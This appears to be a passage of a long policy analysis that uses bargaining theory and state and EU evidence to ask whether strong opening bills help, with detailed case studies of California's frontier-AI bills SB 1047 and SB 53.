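Suppose there is an even chance that a second bill, at 4, will follow a veto. A moderate governor, whose ideal is 3, ends up one point from it if the second bill comes and three points from it otherwise. The average distance is two points, so the moderate will veto any first bill above 5, and the most the sponsor can get from a moderate falls from 6 to 5. With a one-in-four chance that the governor is a sceptic, the strong opening is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 4 = 4.25, compared with 4.5 if there could be no second bill. The prospect of a second bill therefore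 doesn't always help the side that opens strongly, because a governor who knows about it has less reason to accept the first.

This analysis implies that legislatures will make concessions when they pass a vetoed bill again. Important bills should attract more vetoes and return more often, but with smaller concessions, because powerful advocates keep them on the agenda and both sides can bargain harder. Vetoes of important bills should become less common at the end of a session, when governors have no time left to benefit from a reputation. A governor who expects several related bills may veto the first partly to influence the rest.

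A threat can have a similar effect without a veto. Cameron and McCarty describe a model in which a president makes a speech before Congress writes the bill. Congress concedes more after a threatening speech than after a friendly one, even though the president may be bluffing. Studies of threats by presidents from Truman to Clinton strongly support this model. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* focuses on how presidents whose opponents controlled Congress used both threats and vetoes to win concessions.

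A rival explanation is that the legislature wants the veto. Legislators may pass a popular bill they know the president will reject, to convince voters that the president holds extreme views. This "blame game" works only if voters are paying attention and unsure what the president thinks. Cameron and McCarty cite evidence that vetoes lower presidents' approval ratings, and a study of newspaper coverage which found that journalists had predicted most vetoes. If vetoes resulted from legislators misjudging what the president would accept, they should have been harder to predict.

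The evidence for the bargaining models is good overall, but it comes mostly from presidents since the Second World War, and some of it is disputed. *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions* (Cameron 2012) responds to a paper that compared two models of vetoes with how often Congress overrode vetoes and found the models inadequate. Laboratory research on the ultimatum game gives another reason for caution. In this game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People often refuse small shares, although any share is better than nothing. A governor might similarly veto a bill at 5.9 because it feels like an insult.

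### What governors ask for and what they get

Researchers can also compare what governors ask of legislatures with what they get. Kousser and Phillips, in *The Power of American Governors*, followed 1,088 proposals that governors in 28 states made in their State of the State addresses. The addresses date from 2001 and 2006, according to the magazine Governing. Legislatures passed 41 per cent of the proposals, enacted a compromise on another 18 per cent, and did neither for the remaining 41 per cent.

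*Gubernatorial Power and the Nationalization of State Politics* (Nolette, 2013), a review of Kousser and Phillips's book, highlights the book's findings that governors were more successful when they limited their agendas to a few items and moderated their ideology. Governors who gained politically from taking a stand, for instance because they hoped to run for president, made more ideological proposals and passed fewer of them. This seems to support modest openings, but a success rate counts a small proposal the same as a large one. Kousser and Phillips dealt with this by scoring proposals for their impact. The scores helped to explain why some governors kept winning after their popularity collapsed, by showing that they had started asking for much less.

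Governors did better on budgets. Each dollar of change in total spending or revenue that a governor proposed in January was associated with about 70 cents of change in the final deal. Kousser and Phillips argue that bargaining over budgets works differently from bargaining over other laws, because a state has to have a budget. Without one, the government may shut down and everyone gets blamed, whereas little happens if legislators ignore a governor's policy proposal. So the budget result doesn't mean that a sponsor who pads a bill will get 70% of what they ask for.

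They compare budget talks to a staring match, in which each side loses something in every round without a deal and the more patient side wins. The model behind this has a simple solution. If a deal in the next round is worth a fraction d of the same deal today, with d₁ for the side that makes the first offer and d₂ for the other, the first side receives a share of

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

Suppose a part-time legislature makes the first offer and values a deal in the next round at 80 per cent of the same deal today, while the governor values it at 90 per cent. The legislature gets about 36 per cent of what they are bargaining over, and the governor gets 64 per cent. If both valued the later deal at 90 per cent, the legislature would get about 53 per cent.

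*The Roots of Executive Power* (Kousser and Phillips 2007) tested the role of patience in bargaining over state budgets for the fiscal years 1988 to 2004. Where legislators worked part-time for low pay, each extra percentage point that the governor requested went with 0.86 of a point in the budget that passed. The figure was 0.46 in states with full-time, well-paid legislatures and 0.70 in states in between. Part-time legislators have other jobs to return to, so a special session is harder on them. An AI company that opposes a bill is in the opposite position, and the bill's sponsor can't outwait it, because delay does the company no harm and keeps the law it prefers in place.

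There is also little reason to think the governors padded their requests. Kousser and Phillips argue that voters and supporters learn from a budget proposal what the governor stands for, and that a governor would find it hard to explain a tactical exaggeration to them. If the requests were sincere, we can't infer from the 70-cent figure what an inflated request would have achieved.

### Extreme positions in the European Union

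EU negotiations are a closer parallel in one respect, because many governments bargain over the text of each law. Researchers typically ask experts where each government stood on the disputed issues, then compare those positions with the outcome. Arregui and Thomson, in *States' bargaining success in the European Union*, did this for a wide range of controversies before and after the EU's 2004 enlargement. They measured each state's success by how close the final decision was to what it had wanted, and found no clear winners.

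According to Brown (2018), governments with extreme positions struggle to win support in the Council, while those near the centre find others more receptive, whatever their own bargaining power. Brown calls this a form of luck. A government that happens to want what most others want will get an outcome it likes even if it persuades no one.

This is bad news for a sponsor who sincerely wants a very strong law, but it doesn't settle whether exaggerating helps. If three governments want 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and settle on the average, the result is 50. If the third government claims to want 100, the average rises to about 57, which is 23 points from its real preference instead of 30. A researcher who believed the claim would record the gap as 43 points and conclude that the government had done badly. If the three settle on the middle government's position instead of the average,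 the result is 50 either way, and exaggerating doesn't help.

A sponsor who needs one more vote in a legislature often has to satisfy the member who might supply it, and making the demand more extreme doesn't change what that member wants. But stated positions can shift during bargaining. *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions*, by Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, examines issues in 28 Commission proposals and treats these shifts as a fundamental part of the process. Researchers also disagree about how to measure success in bargaining. *How the European Union does not work* challenges some of the concepts and methods in earlier research, including Arregui and Thomson's.

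### Lobbying and the status quo

In the best-known study of lobbying in Washington, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on and interviewed more than 300 people involved. After four years, policy on roughly six in ten issues had not changed. The side with more money didn't win reliably, partly because wealthy groups often opposed one another and partly because existing policy already reflected earlier victories.

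People who defend existing law have an easier task than those who want to change it. They can block a bill in any committee, in either chamber or at the governor's desk, whereas its sponsor has to win at every stage. Opponents also don't need to agree on an alternative. They can often succeed by raising doubts about cost or unintended effects, or by keeping busy legislators working on something else.

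But when policy did change, the change was more often substantial than marginal, so shrinking a bill doesn't guarantee that it will pass. If a sponsor has to overcome years of inertia anyway, it might make sense to ask for a law that is worth the effort. However, this isn't evidence that strong openings cause large changes. Major reforms may have passed because an election or a crisis created a majority for them, and the same request would probably have failed in an ordinary year.

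### How a strong provision creates opponents

A strong provision can bring in opponents who would otherwise have ignored the bill. Much of the effort of fighting a bill comes at the start, when a company has to work out what the text means for its business, hire lobbyists, agree on a position and find allies. It will do this only if it has enough to lose.

Suppose campaigning against a bill costs a company $1 million to start and another $100,000 to finish, and lowers the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. If the bill contains only a reporting duty that would cost the company $2 million, opposing it is worth 0.1 × $2 million = $200,000. The campaign would cost $1.1 million, so the company stays out. If the sponsor adds a liability rule that would cost the company another $20 million, opposing the bill is worth $2.2 million, and the company joins the campaign.

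The sponsor then removes the liability rule. Opposing what remains is again worth only $200,000, but the company has already spent the first million and needs only another $100,000 to continue. It therefore keeps fighting the weakened bill, which it would have ignored if the sponsor had introduced it in that form.

Companies may have other reasons to stay opposed. A provision the sponsor deletes in June can return in August, and a new regulator could impose something similar later. A company that has told its staff, investors and allies that the bill is dangerous may find it awkward to change its mind. After winning one concession, it may also expect more, and can reject an acceptable text in the hope of a better one, like the governor who vetoes an acceptable bill.

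Large business associations employ lobbyists all year round, so opposing one more bill costs them little, and they will probably oppose modest bills too. A strong provision is more likely to affect whether newcomers oppose a bill. These include start-ups, investors, university researchers and developers of open models, who don't usually follow committee hearings. Legislators may find them more sympathetic than a large company.

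A strong provision can also attract supporters. Safety groups and unions may work hard for a bill with real penalties, but lose interest if the sponsor trades those penalties away and leaves only reporting requirements. The bill's opponents may keep fighting it even then. Supporters also tend to have less at stake individually, because they share the benefit of safer technology with everyone else, while a handful of companies pay most of the cost.

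### Demands from outside the bill

A sponsor doesn't have to make the extreme demand personally. Activists might call for a complete halt to frontier AI development, and a bill that only requires audits could look reasonable by comparison. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. It could also hurt the bill, if people come to associate everyone who wants regulation with the activists.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, in the animal rights movement in one experiment and the climate movement in the other. Some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. These participants supported the moderate group more, even though its description was the same for everyone. The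 moderate group seemed less radical to them by comparison, and they identified with it more closely.

The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda. A demand for a stricter law is part of a group's agenda. On this evidence, a group that calls for a total ban on frontier models through letters and peaceful meetings won't necessarily make an audit bill look moderate. A violent group might, but the harm it would cause is an overwhelming objection, and the experiments didn't measure how targeted companies, legislators or the police would respond.

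The participants were also members of the public who reported how they felt shortly after reading a few paragraphs. They had no stake in the outcome, and no lobbyist was trying to change their minds. In politics, opponents can try to erase the contrast by describing the moderate group as a front for the radical one. The effect also gives companies no reason to reciprocate, because the smaller request comes from someone else. A company that has fended off calls for a ban won't feel it owes anything to the sponsor of an audit bill. In Cialdini's research, having a different person make the smaller request was enough to remove the advantage.

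### A technical bill with few voters watching

Most voters will never hear about a bill that sets rules for training frontier models, and fewer still will know which clauses a committee removed. A legislature therefore gains little from playing the blame game, because hardly anyone would notice the veto it provoked. A veto is more likely to reflect a real disagreement or a misjudgement. Radical flanks should also matter less, unless the activists make the issue famous, and a sponsor wins fewer supporters by taking a heroic stand on such a bill.

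The agenda-setter model doesn't depend on voters, so its main point, that the governor compares the final text with existing law, still applies. But without strong public opinion as a guide, the governor's view of the right law may depend heavily on the few people who follow the bill. In the earlier example, if lobbyists persuade a governor who wanted 3 to want 2, the strongest bill the governor will sign falls from 6 to 4. Mobilising new opponents is then especially damaging to the bill, since the governor may hear from very few supporters.

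A single scale fits a technical bill less well than it fits a price. A governor who would sign a long list of audit and reporting duties might veto a much shorter bill because it contained liability provisions. Cameron and McCarty say it is still unclear how much veto bargaining changes when preferences have several dimensions and each side is trying to send signals. For a sponsor, knowing which clause the governor objects to may be more useful than having spare provisions to trade. A strong first draft can help reveal this if the governor's staff object while the legislature can still change the text.

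## California's SB 1047: a strong bill amended, passed and vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an outline of his plans before he introduced SB 1047. The outline, SB 294 of September 2023, was an intent bill. It declared what legislators hoped to enact but was not eligible to go through the normal process that year. Legislators sometimes use intent bills to collect comments, according to his office's accompanying press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

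Under SB 294, frontier developers would tell the state which dangers they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs. A reviewing body would assess these plans and audit companies where necessary. Companies that failed to guard against foreseeable dangers would face "strong liability". Cloud computing firms would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model. The law firm Akin pointed out in *California Senate Bill 294* that the outline did not define "frontier".

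The first text of SB 1047, which Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, is a better starting point than SB 294. SB 294 was his first public text and so, strictly, his opening position, but companies had little to bargain over until they knew whom the law would cover and what it would require. The SB 1047 text contained a shutdown duty, a perjury penalty and rules on pricing, none of which appeared in the 2023 press release. Wiener may have left them out of the outline or added them during the months of consultation he had promised.

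### What the February text asked for

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any others likely to perform as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, even after outside experts had modified it. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

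A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination.

The bill contained strong versions of seven of the eight provisions on the checklist. It barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, allowed fines before any harm occurred, imposed the shutdown duty and created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Developers had 72 hours to report incidents and faced fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. The bill also protected employee whistleblowers from retaliation. The provision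 on independent audits was weak because it called for outside auditors "as appropriate".

The text also went beyond the checklist. It barred developers from starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, let the state's Attorney General ask a court to order a model deleted, and required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

### How the text changed

Legislators amended SB 1047 at least nine times, judging by the dates in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* and on the printed bill. Most of the important changes came in June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill, and in August, shortly before the final votes.

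The April column in the table follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as it stood on 16 April. The June column follows the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The last version is the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed and sent to the governor. The final column shows who wanted each change, and draws partly on CalChamber's objections in April and on a letter that Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, sent to an Assembly committee on 23 July. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model.

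| Provision | 7 February | 16 April | June | Enrolled text | Main objectors to the earlier wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance"; exemption if the developer can exclude a hazardous capability | Same, but seeking the exemption is optional | "Reasonable assurance"; no exemption | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic |
| Perjury | Applies to certificates of exemption | Applies to annual compliance certificates too | Still in the bill | None; a senior officer signs a statement | CalChamber, Anthropic |
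| Frontier Model Division | New office in the Department of Technology | Same | Moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | Abolished; the agency takes its main powers, under a nine-member board | CalChamber, Anthropic |
| Enforcement before harm | Fines for any violation; injunctions only for harm or imminent risk | Same | Same | Most fines only for harm or imminent risk; no such limit on injunctions | Anthropic |
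| Modified models | Original developer's duties extend to modified copies | Same | Anyone who fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations becomes a developer | Same, if the fine-tuning also costs over $10 million | Supporters of open models, Anthropic |
| Shutdown duty | All copies and modified versions held by "a person" | Same | Training, the model, and modified versions the developer controls | Training, and only models and versions the developer controls | Supporters of open models |

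Later versions of the bill were stronger than the February text in some respects. By April the perjury penalty covered more documents. In June the committee proposed mandatory audits from 2028, and Wiener accepted its amendments at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. The enrolled text moved the start of the audits to 2026 and made them annual, but developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

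Whistleblower protection also expanded from the February version, which covered employees who reported violations of the bill. The enrolled text added employees who reported a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law, and it extended protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks.

By June, amendments had removed the ban on starting to train a dangerous model but kept the ban on releasing one. The 72-hour deadline did not change. The percentages used to set fines also stayed the same, but in the enrolled bill they were based on the cost of computing power alone. For a model that cost $150 million excluding labour, of which $100 million was for computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have fallen from $15 million to $10 million.

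All eight provisions reached the governor in some form, and two of them were stronger than in the first draft. This fits the prediction that a strong opening preserves more demands after amendment, but anchoring may not be the reason. Wiener had a large majority in his own chamber and a sympathetic committee in the other, and those legislators might have strengthened a modest bill too.

### What the August concessions did

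The August amendments mostly answered objections from industry. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, gives the sponsors' reasons for them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because developers can't foresee every harm and because courts already use the reasonable-care standard in ordinary liability cases. The new wording also listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

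The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division because of worries about overhead. But its powers to update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors passed to the existing Government Operations Agency, and the rules for auditors changed from advisory to binding. Eliminating the division was therefore a smaller concession to opponents of a new regulator than it sounds.

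The enrolled bill limited most fines to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It also removed a restriction on injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The February version had allowed them only in those same cases. Calvin explains that California courts already grant injunctions only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so the practical difference may have been small. A developer's lawyer could still read the changes as narrowing the power to fine and broadening the power to sue.

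Even sympathetic readers misdescribed the amended bill. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that the Attorney General could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophic event, but the text contains no such limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* (thezvi) that developers could be fined if their violation caused or enabled critical harm, but a violation that injured one person or damaged property was enough. If supporters found the final text hard to follow, a start-up founder or a member of the governor's staff might reasonably have distrusted it.

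### Open models

Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The February text would have made this very difficult for a covered model without an exemption. The developer would have had to prevent people from using the model, or any version derived from it, to cause critical harm, even though a company can't monitor every copy of weights it has published. The developer would also have had to place requirements on people who made modified versions.

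CalChamber objected in April that the definition of a safety incident would require developers to monitor all later uses. The shutdown duty caused particular alarm because it covered copies on computers in the possession of "a person", and wasn't explicitly limited to the developer's own computers. A hostile reader could conclude that a company had to be able to switch off a model on a stranger's laptop.

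The June text limited the shutdown duty to modified versions under the developer's control, and the committee wrote that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The fine-tuning threshold also helped smaller developers. In August legislators added a $10 million minimum that no agency could lower, so anyone who spent less than that adapting an open model would have no duties under the bill.

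These changes protected people who modify open models better than they protected the companies that publish them. Under the enrolled text, a publisher still had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not cause or enable critical harm. A company might have decided that it could not meet this standard once strangers could remove its safeguards. The worry about open models therefore remained partly justified, although the bill did not ban open release.

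House Science Committee Democrats published a 7 August letter to Wiener that contained support for some provisions and objections to others, including the treatment of open models. The August amendments came a week later and didn't end the opposition from these Democrats.

### Drafting faults and false claims

Some critics of SB 1047 identified real mistakes. The February text covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of cost, so it might eventually have applied to small companies as training got cheaper. By June, the bill included a $100 million cost threshold, which fixed the problem.

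Anthropic found other problems with the bill. It required developers to describe precise, repeatable tests before starting a training run that might last months, although they would learn what to test for during the run. It could also be read as barring outsiders from testing a model until it had already been tested. The August amendments moved the duty to record specific tests from before training to before release, and the enrolled text lets developers use a model for "reasonable evaluation" beforehand.

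At least one apparent mistake remained in the enrolled text, which counts a fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a new model nor a derivative, unless they also combined it with other software. The drafters presumably meant to spare the person who did the fine-tuning and leave the original developer responsible, which is how Consumer Watchdog understood the change. A court might have reached that result anyway, since the bill also required the developer to take care that the original model did not enable critical harm.

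The false claims that Brookings documented, by contrast, misstated what the bill required. The claim about start-ups and academics was wrong by the summer, when the bill covered only developers who spent over $100 million on training or, from August, over $10 million on fine-tuning. The claim about jail was wrong because perjury requires a knowingly false statement. The April text also excused good-faith errors about exemptions if the developer reported them promptly and stopped using the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected two further claims, that the bill created a licensing system and that it banned models above a certain size.

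But several of the false claims had a basis in earlier drafts. The bill once lacked a cost threshold, the shutdown duty once seemed to reach other people's computers, and the perjury clause stayed until August. Opponents exaggerated these problems and kept repeating the claims after the text had changed. This is the best evidence in the case that a first draft can do lasting damage, but it counts against careless drafting more than against strong provisions. Wiener could have introduced a bill that required audits and allowed fines before any harm occurred, while stating clearly whom it covered.

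### Anthropic's counter-offer and OpenAI's refusal

Anthropic's letter of 23 July was the most detailed counter-offer from a frontier developer. The company refused to support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if legislators adopted every change it listed. If they adopted only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic wanted to replace enforcement before harm with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be truthful about it, but could decide what it contained. If a weakness in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist or other outsider had caused it. Anthropic argued that this is fair because AI developers, unlike laptop manufacturers, can train their product to refuse to help plan an attack.

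Anthropic based its case against detailed rules on experience. Its leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy, and applying it to a single product launch revealed many ambiguities. The company argued that a state office that had never built a frontier model would probably make worse mistakes, and developers would have to comply with them. But relying on deterrence instead works poorly for the disasters the bill addressed, since a company can't compensate thousands of dead people and may go bankrupt before it pays anyone. Anthropic's proposal partly met this objection by allowing the state to act on an imminent catastrophic risk.

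The August amendments granted three of Anthropic's six main requests almost in full. They abolished the Frontier Model Division, removed the pricing rules and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They partly granted a fourth request, to narrow enforcement before harm occurred. But cloud companies still had to identify their customers, and whistleblower protection stayed broad. Among the smaller requests, Wiener agreed to remove the perjury clause but kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. The company had also proposed that fine-tuning should count as creating a new model only if it cost more than $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a $300 million model, that would have raised the threshold from $10 million to $30 million.

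Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill was now "halfway" between the company's version and the original, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was "not certain of this". Wiener had made many concessions and received a careful list of pros and cons in return, which was consistent with Anthropic's promise in July to support the bill only if it got the whole package.

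The result looks like the split-the-difference outcomes that researchers have found in price bargaining, and it offers some support for padding. The pricing rules and the perjury clause did little for safety, so Wiener lost almost nothing by giving them up, and doing so helped make his concessions look substantial. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion. In July it blamed provisions outside the bill's "safety core" for much of the opposition. In August it wrote that the bill's proponents had underestimated the problem of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". Anthropic had an interest in blaming the provisions it wanted to remove, but the perjury clause is a good example of the problem it described.

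OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government, an objection that no amendment to a state bill could meet. Anthropic agreed that Congress might be the best place for such rules but doubted it would act in time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all adopted voluntary safety frameworks similar to the protocols the bill required, so the cost of complying with that part of the bill can't explain why they disagreed about it.

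Others had objected from the start. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, attacked the bill on 20 February, 13 days after its introduction. The title of ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) suggests that it too thought California was the wrong place to regulate. Politico reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, also opposed the first text. Investors objected later. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would discourage investment and weaken America's lead in technology. A narrower bill might not have drawn opposition from newcomers like Andreessen Horowitz and the start-ups it funds.

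### What the votes show

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown despite months of concessions, which a sponsor hopes will reduce it.

The change may have been smaller than it looks. The Senate has 40 members, so seven did not vote in May and only one did not vote in August. Almost all the new "no" votes could have come from senators who had not voted in May. The totals could mean that only two of the bill's 32 original supporters changed their position, with one voting against it and one not voting. We would need to compare the roll calls to know whether more senators switched in opposite directions, which the totals would not show.

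The two Senate votes were also on different questions. In May, senators were sending the bill to the Assembly, where they could expect further changes, and the campaign against it had not yet peaked. In August, they were voting on a text that the governor might sign within weeks and that was stronger on audits than the May version. A senator could have switched from yes to no for reasons unrelated to the strength of the opening position.

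The votes show that concessions failed to reduce recorded opposition, but they are weak evidence that the opening position caused that opposition. The legislature passed the bill comfortably, so the margin mattered mainly for a possible veto override, which needed 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate vote exceeded its threshold, while the Assembly vote fell six short. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the bill's last action as the Senate's pending consideration of the veto, with no override vote.

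### Newsom's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be at least as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

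The objection that size is a poor guide to danger is a reason to widen the law to cover some smaller models, while the objection that it burdens harmless uses of large models is a reason to narrow it by exempting some of those uses. A bill that made both changes would regulate uses instead of developers and affect far more companies than SB 1047 did, so Wiener could hardly have won over the start-ups with it.

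On its face, Newsom's veto message concerns the bill's basic design, not a provision that Wiener could have traded away. Newsom did not single out the shutdown duty, the audits, the fines, the reporting deadline or the whistleblower rules as reasons for the veto, and he mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only to describe what the bill would do. His complaint about "stringent standards" might cover some of these provisions, but he didn't say which he would remove.

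He also rejected several of the opponents' favourite arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He said developers must adopt safety protocols and bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences.

Newsom's veto message was a public justification, so it may have left out his real reasons. He may have wanted to avoid a fight with the AI industry, which he praised in the message for basing 32 of its 50 leading companies in California. He chose Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, to help develop new guardrails. Fortune (2024) notes that she had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her own AI start-up had raised $230 million. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, California Democrats in Congress, had also opposed the bill. This doesn't prove that lobbying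 led to the veto, but Newsom had heard objections from people he was likely to take seriously.

### Whether a smaller opening would have worked

The best argument for opening with a smaller bill starts from what Newsom accepted in his veto message. A bill requiring large developers to publish and follow safety protocols, with penalties for violations, would have matched much of it. A year later he signed such a bill, SB 53, even though it also singled out the largest models and companies, so his objection to regulating by size was evidently not absolute.

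The timing of the concessions also supports this case. The perjury clause was in the bill for more than six months, and legislators removed it only about six weeks before the veto. If Wiener had introduced the August text in February, opponents would have lost some of their most effective arguments, and fewer academics and start-up founders might have asked Newsom to veto the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047.

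The best argument on the other side is that a modest bill would have met the same objections, if the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons. He wanted evidence about where AI was heading, which neither a modest bill nor a strong one could have supplied in February 2024. By the time he signed SB 53, the expert group he had commissioned had published its report. A modest bill would also have needed a way to decide which companies it covered, and any threshold based on size would have been open to the same criticism. OpenAI's preference for federal rules applied to weak state laws as much as strong ones.

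Supporters doubted that the bill was as demanding as Newsom's veto message implied. Mowshowitz replied to the message line by line on his blog, thezvi, and argued that the required safeguards mostly came down to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. On that reading, little was left to cut. But the enrolled text also contained annual audits, a ban on unsafe releases and a general duty of reasonable care, and Newsom could have asked for a bill without them. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

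Neither case is conclusive, but I think the evidence that Newsom would have signed a smaller final bill is stronger than the evidence that Wiener needed to open with a smaller one. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, but that doesn't show he would have refused the same text in 2024 because an earlier draft had been harsher. Wiener could have opened with his February bill, cut it down to published protocols and whistleblower protection in August, and still got it signed.

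Wiener had little reason to cut that far at the time. The bill was passing easily, and each further concession risked losing him the support of the groups that had sponsored it. In mid-August Newsom's office told the Los Angeles Times (2024) only that the governor would judge the bill on its merits if it reached him. If Newsom's staff gave Wiener a clearer warning in private, neither side made it public while the legislature could still change the text.

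## California's SB 53: a small bill enlarged and then trimmed

After the veto, Wiener introduced a bill in early 2025 that left out nearly everything companies had fought over. The early text of SB 53 mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies who disclosed significant risks and started the planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that start-ups and academics could use for free or at low cost. Both ideas came from SB 1047.

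The opening version of SB 53 included only one of the eight provisions on the checklist, whistleblower protection. It had no ban on unsafe release, shutdown duty, audits, new regulator or incident reporting. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. But SB 1047 had also passed its first Senate vote almost unanimously, so the easy vote did not indicate how SB 53 would end.

### A report that neither side wrote

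Newsom had meanwhile asked three experts to lead a study of frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their team published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June. In it, Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". They favoured disclosure of safety practices, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside assessment, and took no position on any bill.

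The report changed what the two sides argued about. In 2024 they had disagreed about whether SB 1047 was reasonable, each by its own standard. In 2025 both said that SB 53 should follow the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, reproduces their letters. Supporters matched the bill's four main duties to passages in the report. CalChamber and its allies quoted other passages, including a warning about publishing specific vulnerabilities. They also wanted the bill to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to that already posed by older technology such as search engines.

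The governor had commissioned the report, so neither side could easily dismiss it. It also gave Wiener a better idea of what Newsom might sign than he'd had in 2024. But it set out principles and left legislators to decide the size of fines, the reporting deadline and the revenue threshold, so these were still open to bargaining.

### How the bill grew in July

Three weeks after the final report, Wiener rewrote the bill. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July, he presented the new duties as a way to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The text of 8 July required any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish and follow a safety protocol, publish a report on the risks of each new model, and disclose its assessments of risks from models it used internally. The company also had to report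 critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The Attorney General could sue over violations, but the bill left the size of the penalty blank.

Wiener emphasised what he had left out, ending one social media message about the amendments with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

On 16 July the Assembly committee strengthened the bill further, with Wiener's agreement. It added annual independent audits from 2030 to check whether companies had followed their own protocols, arguing that companies shouldn't judge their own compliance. Companies would have to report incidents within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk, and repeated dangerous violations could cost them $10 million each. The committee also pointed out that New York's legislature had just passed a bill with a shorter reporting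 deadline.

The committee narrowed the bill in one respect, by exempting companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal the week before. The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener where the figure of 100 came from. His spokesman later told the San Francisco Public Press that they "had to pick a number."

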